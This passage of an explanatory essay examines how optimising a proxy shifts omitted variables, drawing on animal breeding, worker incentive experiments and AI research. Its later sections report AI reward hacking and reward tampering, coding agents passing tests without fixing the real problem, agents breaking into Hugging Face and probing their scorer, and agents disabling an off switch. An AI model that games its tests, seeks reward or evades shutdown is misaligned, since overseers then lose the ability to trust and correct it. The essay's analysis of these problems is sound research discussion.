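| Boars | Weak forelegs | 29.5% | 18.4% |
| Boars | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |

The broiler figures compare a commercial strain from 1991 with one that researchers had kept since 1957 without selective breeding. The two strains came from different populations, so some of the difference may have existed before selection. Many of the commercial birds that died after three weeks died suddenly or had leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen linked to heart failure. A likely explanation is that fast growth requires more oxygen, while selection for growth had made the heart and lungs smaller relative to the body.

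In turkeys, one omitted variable, the ability to mate naturally, did reach a limit. Males became so heavy that they injured the hens and could no longer mate. This would have limited further selection for weight, but breeders used artificial insemination for the whole breeding stock and continued selecting.

Other results were weaker or contradictory. In another pig experiment, researchers selected one line for fast growth and another for slow growth, but by the fifth generation this had not significantly affected the soundness of the animals' front legs. Studies of turkey and broiler semen had conflicting results. In dairy cattle, higher milk yield was generally genetically correlated with more udder infections and leg problems, but with fewer ovarian cysts and displaced stomachs. Selecting for yield can therefore worsen some omitted variables and improve others.

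Small studies also made the effect on dairy fertility look larger than it probably was. In an experiment with 20 cows, the selected animals took 217 days to conceive after calving, compared with 74 for the others. In another, with 1,056 observations, the figures were 110 and 99 days. In a third, with 625 observations, the two groups' trends did not differ significantly.

According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg per cow, while the time to a successful conception grew by about 30 days. The University of Minnesota kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a line selected for milk. Yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line but followed the national trends in the selected line. Changes in feeding or housing would have affected both lines,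 so selection is very probably the main cause of both trends.

### A budget inside the animal

Rauw and colleagues favour the resource-allocation theory as an explanation for why more milk or muscle comes at the expense of health. Beilharz, Luxford and Wilkinson developed the theory in 1993 from earlier work. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for growth is unavailable for reproduction, movement or fighting disease. The animal's total resource use is the sum of what each process uses, while its fitness (success in leaving offspring) is the product of its components.

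Suppose an animal can divide 10 units of resources between the number of litters it has and the size of each litter, and each unit adds either one litter or one offspring per litter. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25 offspring, while a split of 8 and 2 gives 16. Natural selection therefore favours moderate values of both. A breeder who selects only for litter size pushes the animal away from this balance, and Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first.

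This is close to the shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that their budget is fixed, whereas selection can increase an animal's appetite and farmers can provide richer feed. When resources increase, several traits can improve together. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* makes the same point about dairy cows and adds that once resources become limited again, further gains must take resources from something else, such as disease resistance.

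The other difference is that breeding depends on the trait it omits. Animals that can't reproduce have no offspring to select from, so fertility can't fall to zero unless people find a workaround, as they did with turkeys. In this respect, fertility is like the useful omitted goods on online platforms, which the optimiser maintains to some extent because its objective depends on them.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that selection first uses up spare resources. Researchers force-fed newly hatched chicks from lines selected for high and low body weight. The low-weight chicks could take 150% more food than they ate by choice, but the high-weight chicks couldn't take any more, which suggests that they were already eating as much as their guts could hold. The low-weight line was also selected, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of selecting for growth. Dairy records show a similar change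 over time. Data from before 1970 show little or no association between yield and poor fertility, but after 1975, as yields grew, studies reported an association more often.

The theory doesn't explain the turkeys' mating problem, which came from their size and shape rather than a shortage of energy. Rauw and colleagues called for more research into the quantities involved, since without those figures the theory can't predict how much health will decline for a given gain in yield.

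### Did fertility recover?

For years, breeders believed that better management would make up for any genetic loss of fertility, which *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes as wrong in hindsight. Since 1994, Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their selection index, the weighted score that breeders use to rank animals. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic trend for fertility in Nordic Holstein bulls has since been upward. Elsewhere the change came later. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge platform, says that selection shifted towards health and reproduction after the problems became apparent around 2000, and calls this response "corrective breeding". *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* points out that by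 2022 no modern dairy index relied on milk traits alone.

Daughter pregnancy rate has risen since 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes the rise partly to selection and partly to management, including scheduled insemination, because actual pregnancy rates rose faster than the cows' genetic merit. Genes still make a considerable difference. In herds that managed all their cows the same way, first-time mothers in the best quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant after 165 days on average, compared with 195 in the worst quarter. The rise since 2000 doesn't show that dairy fertility is back to its 1964 level, or that broilers' legs and hearts have also recovered.

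In principle, breeders could have held fertility constant while giving up little of the gain in protein yield. If they knew every animal's exact genetic merit for both traits, they could select for the part of protein yield that is unrelated to fertility. The gain in protein would be multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the genetic correlation between the traits. That is a loss of less than 2% when the correlation is −0.18, and 20% when it is −0.6. Breeders mainly lacked the information to do this. When a trait's heritability is 0.04, a cow's own record is weak evidence of her genes, so breeders need records from many relatives to estimate her genetic merit.

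### Why flat pay can be best

Workers can also shift effort from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Some of this effort can burden the worker, for example by causing fatigue. The employer can pay for measured performance but can't measure performance on every task. The paper's main example is teaching, where tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

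The model assumes that people do some work without being paid extra for it. Suppose that a teacher on flat pay puts 5 units of effort into each of two tasks, one measured and one not. Let *a* be the extra effort on the measured task beyond 5, and *b* the extra effort on the unmeasured one. A simple private cost is

½*a*² + ½*b*² + *cab*

where *c* shows how the tasks interact. If *c* is positive, effort on one task makes more effort on the other costlier, perhaps because both use the same hours. If it is negative, working on one makes the other easier.

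With a bonus of *p* for each unit of the measured task, the teacher increases effort on it until the effort cost of one more unit equals *p*. This gives *a* = *p*/(1 − *c*²) and *b* = −*ca*. The table shows the effort on each task when *p* is 3.

| How the tasks interact | Measured task | Unmeasured task |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*c* = 0.5) | 9 | 3 |
| They are independent (*c* = 0) | 8 | 5 |
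| They help each other (*c* = −0.5) | 9 | 7 |

So a stronger incentive drains effort from the unmeasured task only when the tasks compete. The best bonus depends on this too. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives

*p* = *B*₁ − *cB*₂

in this example, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. If *c* is 0.5 and the values are 3 and 6, the best bonus is zero. If *c* is −0.5 and the values are 3 and 2, it is 4, which is more than the measured effort is worth by itself, because it also improves the unmeasured task. When measurements are noisy, bonuses make a worker's income uncertain. If the worker dislikes that risk, it usually makes the best bonus smaller.

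Effort on the unmeasured task falls to its lower limit if the worker cares only about total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder who will work a certain number of hours for a fixed price and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The customer can ask for some attention to detail and some to finishing on time. But if the contract adds even a tiny payment for finishing on time, the builder puts all the effort into speed, just as a tiny change in the objective breaks a tie in linear programming. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, a fixed price is the best contract, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

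This result depends heavily on the assumption that people do decent work without a bonus. If workers would do nothing on flat pay, their employer couldn't protect the unmeasured task by removing the bonus.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the model on 126 workers in five Chinese factories, who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for navigation devices. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every product.

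After a baseline period, each worker spent one round with a bonus for hourly output above a target and another with only a letter of encouragement. Half received the bonus first. The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the letter. The defect rate, meaning the share of all possible mistakes that workers made, was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The raw difference between the letter and bonus rates was only marginally significant, but it was clearer when Hong and colleagues compared each worker's own results across the two rounds.

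The results depended on how the factory normally paid workers. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% relative to the letter, and defects also rose. Among those already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4%, with no statistically significant change in defects. In the published paper of the same title, Hong and colleagues (2018) again found a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay. Piece rates may still reduce quality, because the model predicts that workers on them will have moved effort away from quality before any bonus is offered. The experiment couldn't test this because the two groups did different jobs.

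The bonus increased output even after subtracting defects. Whether the factories gained overall would depend on the cost of the bonus and the cost of a faulty product reaching a customer.

Several other studies found little or no harm. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity didn't reduce quality on tasks whose quality managers could observe. They also cite experiments in India and Kenya in which paying teachers for performance improved the rewarded results and didn't harm the unrewarded ones that researchers measured. In another study, an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The reports came faster, and the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their comments to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

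Hong and colleagues think being observed explains much of the difference, because a worker who expects to deal with the same manager again has reason to maintain quality even without a bonus for it. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks, countries and incentives.

In both fields, rewarding a few quantities can shift others a long way, though usually not to a physical limit. Holsteins took a month longer to conceive but still conceived, and workers on the bonus avoided more than 98% of the mistakes they could have made. The harm can still be serious short of a limit, as it was for the broilers' legs. Breeders could see the loss of fertility in their records and eventually changed their objective, but the factory managers couldn't trace the extra defects to the workers who made them.

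## Do trained AI systems optimise hard enough for the argument to apply?

The training process clearly optimises something, but the AI system it produces may not. Similarly, breeders optimised broiler chickens for weight without the chickens ever trying to gain it. Several researchers think this distinction makes Russell's claim a poor guide to modern AI.

People often treat three things in this dispute as one: how strongly training optimised the system, how hard the finished system searches for high-scoring options, and how much power it has to change the world. One can be high while another is low. Holstein cows have been bred for decades to produce more milk, but a cow doesn't look for ways to produce more. A chess program searches through millions of positions but can only move pieces on a board. A child with matches in a dry forest can change a great deal without searching for anything.

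### Do a network's parameters go to extremes?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, argues that textbook optimisation gives people the wrong intuitions about deep learning. Training a neural network is a hard optimisation over a huge number of variables, its parameters. The objective, called the loss, measures errors in the network's output and omits the parameters, just as travel time omits speed. Yet most parameters don't end up enormous, as they should if hard optimisation generally drove omitted variables to extremes. Only a few kinds, such as some that rescale signals inside the network, can grow into the hundreds. Pope also cites a theoretical result that, with a particular choice of starting values, the average change in a parameter during training shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider.

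A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies each of *n* inputs, all either 1 or −1, by a separate parameter, adds the results, and divides the total by √*n*. To raise the output by 1, training can move every parameter by 1/√*n* in the helpful direction. Each of the *n* terms then adds 1/*n* to the output. With a million parameters, each one moves by only 0.001.

Pope's example, which he himself called mostly irrelevant, is a good counterexample to the idea that omitted variables always go to extremes when there are many of them. As with the ball in 100 dimensions, many small changes achieve the result better than a few large ones. But the output still moved by a full unit, even though the parameters hardly changed. Russell's claim is about variables in the world, such as a car's speed, and a network with moderate parameters can still drive a car at full throttle.

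### Being optimised and optimising

Pope's more important argument is that optimising a system hard for an objective need not make that objective the system's goal. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was optimised very heavily to predict text, but it doesn't behave as if low prediction error were its goal. When told in a prompt that it can influence its future training data, such a model doesn't simply choose the texts that are easiest to predict. Pope compares this to water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig out a lake bed to get lower.

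Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards it. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but its training has strengthened its tendency to collect rubbish, not to seek the button.

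Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with it. If the goal in every training room is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. He gives evolution as a precedent, since it selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care about many other things. He cites an earlier distinction between the reward an agent is "optimized by" and the one, if any, that it is "optimizing for".

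Pope and Turner are probably right that a system needn't pursue the objective it was trained on, but omitted variables can still change a lot. Suppose a language model adds a false but comforting sentence to 1% of its answers, and the sentence raises an answer's reward by 0.1. The Boltzmann optimiser, one of the examples in Cross and colleagues' model, multiplies the odds that an answer includes the sentence by e^(0.1*k*), where *k* is the optimiser's power.

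| Power of the optimiser, *k* | Answers with the false sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

The habit ends up close to its upper limit, even though the model needs no goal and does no searching. This is consistent with Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever behaviour earns it. He treats seeking reward for its own sake as a separate problem from tricks such as writing a program that works only on the test cases.

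In the 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, some kinds of answer ended at or near their limits. This shows that training can optimise hard enough for the argument to apply, at least in small models. Outsiders have more trouble judging how hard companies optimise their largest models, because companies seldom publish the rewards they use.

Turner's claim that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward is less secure. He later limited it to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, and winning is also what its training rewards.

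Language models are a special case because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. When Anthropic researchers led a model through a series of tasks that built up to a chance to tamper with its own reward, it tampered in well under 1% of trials. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they showed an interest in their test's scorer. That looks more like pursuit of a score, but information about the scorer could also have helped them pass the test.

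### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned whether an AI with slightly wrong values would do much harm. One of her analogies is the human face. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image look like a face, and a description that left out the nose would allow some horrible results. But image generators have learned from examples to produce faces that pass for photographs. A learned approximation of what people value might likewise be good enough.

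AI systems that produce typical examples apply little optimisation pressure. An image generator, for instance, draws faces much like those in its training data. Searching instead for the image that scores highest as a face under the same model might produce something that looks nothing like one. Similarly, a language model can write sensible essays even though the text to which it assigns the highest probability may be one word or the same word repeated many times.

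Whether Grace's point is reassuring therefore depends on how a system uses what it has learned. Someone who asks a model for one hospital plan will probably get something like the plans people write. Someone who generates 60,000 plans and keeps the one a reward model scores highest is searching much harder with the same learned concept, and Gao and colleagues found that quality can fall under this kind of selection. Better training can also make a concept more reliable under search, as it did for the image classifiers that learned to resist small alterations. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answered Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoided them.

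Current agents do some searching. A coding agent can write a change, run the program's tests, read the errors and try again. The objective of this search is to pass the tests, and anything the tests don't check is an omitted variable. In Redwood Research's account of coding agents in 2026, the existing tests passed while the program kept using its old functions, which fits this pattern. But an agent that stops at the first version to pass applies much less optimisation pressure than one that keeps looking for the highest possible score.

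### Are the errors consistent?

If a system steadily pursued a wrong objective, its errors should be consistent from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

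Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used difficult science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, and questions such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They also had agents attempt 500 software repairs, limiting each attempt to 250 messages and one hour. Not every model did every task.

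Across all the tasks and frontier models, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an explanation unrelated to the models, which is that for many questions, a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can.

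The effect of model size on error consistency depended on question difficulty. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Results for the Gemma3 and Llama3 families also depended on difficulty, except that Llama3's errors didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

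Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function of four variables. They generated 20,000 of the optimiser's paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained the networks on most of them. They then ran the networks for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, they did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

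In a summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What error-incoherence measures

The software repairs show why the measure is easy to misread. Each repair passes or fails each test in a set. If a model passes a test in a proportion *p* of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*. The table applies this formula to four imaginary models on ten tests each.

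| Result on the ten tests | Average pass rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all ten every time | 0% | 0 |
| Always passes five and always fails five | 50% | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 50% | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9 |

The most capable model in the table is the most incoherent by this measure, and the useless model is perfectly coherent. Error-incoherence can still help compare two models with the same pass rate, because it distinguishes a model with fixed weaknesses from one that makes random errors.

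*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) makes a similar objection. A model with tiny errors can score close to 1 for incoherence if almost all of its error is variance, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model can pursue a goal. The post also criticises the study's publicity for encouraging readers to take "incoherence" in its everyday sense. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence.

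A more important limitation for Russell's claim is that the study doesn't test what happens to variables that a bad objective leaves out. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful mistake in the objective, since a correct answer or a passed test was what people wanted. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate where designers specify the objective badly, because the other sources of error shrink as models become more capable. This gives some reason to worry about the variables that such an objective leaves out.

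Random errors also tend to cancel out over many uses of a system, while a small consistent shift adds up. Suppose each of 10,000 conversations shifts some omitted variable by 0.1 on average, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. In a single conversation, the random part is typically much larger than the average shift. Over all 10,000, the average shift adds up to 1,000, but the standard deviation of the random part is only 100. Hägele and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. With groups of up to 32 answers, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. They note that an agent often can't correct itself this way, because many actions are irreversible.

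A system can become less coherent and still become more effective if its abilities grow fast enough. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold and that share halves, effective capability still rises fivefold.

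The study is decent evidence that models available in the summer of 2025 made many inconsistent errors on long tasks, but much weaker evidence about later agents or badly specified objectives.

### What more options change

An AI system's power to change the world is different from both training pressure and search. The toy networks in the study could change only four numbers, and its coding agents worked in a small test environment. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that by July 2026 some agents could affect real systems outside their tests. It didn't show that they could control such systems for long, or that they moved any particular omitted variable to its limit.

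Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem* that it is no comfort if current AIs misbehave only in extreme cases, because more capable agents will have more options.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, gives a more detailed version of this worry. Suppose an AI's values are nearly right, so that its objective correlates with true utility across familiar options. A much more powerful AI searches a far larger space of options, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, a very high score doesn't predict true utility, and the chosen option should be about as good as a random one. For an AI that could rearrange matter on a vast scale, a random option would probably be worthless to people.

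Suppose an AI has 1,000 familiar options, each with a score on the AI's objective and a true utility. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The highest-scoring option scores about 3.2 on average, and its true utility averages 2.9. Suppose the AI then gains a billion unfamiliar options, whose scores and true utilities have the same distributions but are uncorrelated. The highest score rises to about 6.1 and almost certainly belongs to an unfamiliar option, so the true utility of the highest-scoring option averages about 0.

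The result depends on how far the correlation falls. If the correlation is 0.6 among the unfamiliar options, true utility averages 3.7, and the larger search does better than the smaller one. The two searches do equally well when it is about 0.48. Even a large fall in correlation can therefore be harmless if enough of the additional options are good.

Carlsmith says his argument isn't "airtight" and needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. Kwa and colleagues' results on heavy-tailed errors supply part of that account. Carlsmith also cites Grace's point that Yudkowsky's best-known examples of fragile value, such as a future without boredom or without consciousness, are quite specific kinds of small difference. Other small differences might do much less damage.

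The argument may also prove too much, because it sets no minimum on how different two sets of values must be and so applies to people as well. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agrees about most everyday choices with a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty. If every small difference were ruinous under extreme optimisation, almost nobody could safely trust anyone else with that much power. Carlsmith expects that many people would do far better than an AI with an arbitrary goal. He suggests that working out which differences between people are harmless could help show which errors in an AI's values would be harmless too.

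## What keeps omitted variables within safe limits?

Dantzig stopped his program from recommending 200 bouillon cubes a day by capping them at three, but it then recommended bran and molasses instead. Because a cap protects only the variable someone thought to cap, researchers have looked for remedies that also protect variables nobody has listed. Some make the objective less demanding, while others restrict how much the optimiser may change or how hard it may search.

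### A modest target

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked whether Russell's claim still holds when the objective is only an ordinary result. He imagined an AI that can make 10 widgets by the conventional method, 15 by an efficient method, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI that maximises the number of widgets has an enormous incentive to take over, but one that aims for exactly 15 seems to have none, because the efficient method already yields 15.

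But production varies from day to day. Suppose the AI minimises the average of (*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets and *m* is its average. Writing *v* − 15 as (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − 15) and squaring gives

(*v* − *m*)² + 2(*v* − *m*)(*m* − 15) + (*m* − 15)²

The middle term averages zero, because *v* − *m* does. The expected loss is therefore

variance of *v* + (*m* − 15)²

For a factory that averages 15 widgets, the second term is zero. If its output has a standard deviation of 2, the loss is still 4, and the AI can lower it only by making production steadier. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interrupt the work. Armstrong concluded that the AI would push the variance to an unusually low value, so a harmless-looking target could give it a reason to seek control of the world.

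This incentive is much weaker than the maximiser's. Perfect control would lower the loss by only 4, so a penalty of 5 for taking over a supplier would always outweigh it. A maximiser that could gain 10⁶⁰ widgets would outweigh almost any fixed penalty. A target range weakens the incentive further. If output is roughly normal and the AI scores 1 for any number from 10 to 20 and 0 otherwise, the ordinary factory already averages about 0.988. An AI that accepted an average of 0.98 would leave the suppliers alone, but one that maximised its average score would still pursue the last 0.012.

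### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that keeps every omitted variable at its starting value. The designers define the proxy as true utility with the omitted variables fixed at those values. The proxy and true utility are then equal in every state the optimiser can reach, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility.

Holding omitted variables at their starting values can prevent any improvement. The content feed started with revenue and engagement quality at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, which used the whole budget of 100. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, only 2 units remain for the other two goods, and the starting state already makes the best use of them. The system therefore can't improve anything, although a trade could have raised true utility from 16 to 20. If diversity and well-being had started at 5, the system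 would have had 48 spare units and could have reached 20 without changing either.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave a large and unknown set of variables unchanged. Almost all actions also use some energy, space or time, so a strict ban on side effects would rule out nearly all of them.

### Penalties for side effects

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract *β* × *d* from the agent's reward, where *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Even a mild penalty should make a robot crossing a room walk around a vase, since the detour takes only a few extra seconds. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty.

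The relative reachability measure needs no list of valuable objects. In a simple world, the reachability of a state is *γ* to the power *N*, where *N* is the number of steps needed to reach it and *γ* is slightly below 1. With *γ* = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with that vase intact, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody mentioned vases, and breaking a second vase increases the penalty.

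Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues developed from this idea, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary objectives. The rationale, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably has a large effect on the true one too. Suppose an agent that does nothing could earn 10 on one auxiliary objective and 20 on another, and some action would change these to 7 and 26. The changes, 3 and 6, add up to 9, and dividing by the original total of 30 gives a penalty of 0.3 before the designer scales it. Gains count as well as losses, so an agent is also penalised for acquiring a lot of money or control.

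Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures on a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

| Task | What the agent did wrong | Penalties that led to this or failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Walk past a sushi conveyor belt to a goal | Took a dish away before a diner could eat it | Both measures, compared with the starting state |
| Take a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks | Collected the reward, then put the vase back to break | Most versions of both, compared with a world in which the agent never acted |
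| Push a box out of the way | Pushed it into a corner, where it stuck | A cruder penalty that treated all irreversible changes alike |

Eating sushi is irreversible, so an agent that must preserve the starting state has a reason to prevent it. If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never acted, an intact vase counts as a departure, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Both measures avoided all three failures when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that one step.

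These results are encouraging, but they relied on information that a designer who can't measure what matters wouldn't have. For each penalty and task, the researchers tried eight values of *β* and kept the one that worked best by the designer's true preferences. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs for a world with a million states. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so the penalty would ignore coffee spilt in the car because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

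In another test, the agent could disable an off switch. Penalties that counted only losses, measured against a world in which the agent never acted, let it disable the switch. Penalties that counted every change prevented this, but they also discourage changes that people would welcome.

### Penalties on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati point out that attainable utility preservation requires the designer to calculate the best possible result for each auxiliary objective and offers no principled way to set the strength of the penalty. They replaced the auxiliary objectives with scores from language models. Their method strengthens the penalty after a violation and relaxes it after safe actions, aiming for a violation rate the user chooses.

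In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure in ten runs of 100 steps each. Five overseers, all using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each available action for qualities such as honesty and harm. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
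| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. Rewards varied considerably between runs, so small differences mean little.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off among language-model agents that could do one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% among the "trap" favours, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The paper suggests that automatic reports of downstream errors can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

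In both studies, the designers had named what they wanted to protect, which was honesty in one and the absent team's work in the other. The studies show that a penalty can restrain a language model, but they don't test the original hope that penalising change in general will protect things nobody thought of.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let designers replace the proxy as the world changes. At each check, the designers choose the variables with the highest sensitivity, or extra utility per unit of extra cost. At the start of the feed example, revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have a sensitivity of 1/14, so the designers choose their original proxy. When all four goods reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, and the designers stop. True utility is then 20, the highest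 feasible value.

The rule guarantees improvement only if the optimiser never wastes resources, meaning it lowers an omitted variable only to raise a measured one. Without that condition, it might wreck diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the safest policy in that case is to switch it off at once. The optimiser must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check.

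Even then, the process can stall before it reaches the best state, so they combine both remedies to get there. At each step, the optimiser may trade only the most sensitive variable against the least sensitive, and must keep all the others fixed. The table shows this for a feed with a less even start.

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
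| Start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8.06 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 5.74 | 3 | 5 | 5.74 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 5 | 5.74 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 4.58 | 5 | 5.20 | 20.0 |

They prove that this process converges to the best feasible state, under assumptions that include compactness and rule out increasing returns.

Neth replies that the remedy requires the measurements whose absence caused the problem. To find the most and least sensitive variables, the designers must know the sensitivity of every variable, including well-being. If they could measure all of that, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy. Holding the other variables constant raises the same difficulty. Dairy breeders managed a rough version of the remedy when they added fertility to their selection indexes, but they already had fertility records.

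Neth prefers a looser strategy, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when they notice things getting worse, then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell because harm may appear late or have another cause. Facebook, for instance, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about removing quality terms from its ranking if it had checked users' activity only after a month. The strategy also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off.

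### Knowing when to stop

In 2024, Karwowski and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that doesn't require observing true utility. The rule instead uses a limit on how far the proxy and true utility can disagree, expressed as an angle. When both are weighted sums, each has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the angle between these directions is at most *θ*, any step that makes an angle of less than 90° − *θ* with the proxy's direction must raise true utility.

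In the feed, true utility gives all four goods a weight of 1, and the proxy gives weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The angle between them, *θ*, is 45°, so the designers should stop when the system's direction of travel is also 45° from the proxy's. On the route from (1, 1, 7, 7), that angle starts at 8° and grows as the budget forces the system to give up more diversity and well-being for each gain. It reaches 45° when all four goods are at 5. If the designers knew only that *θ* was at most 60°, they would stop at 30°, where true utility is 19.3, only slightly less than the 20 they would reach at 45°.

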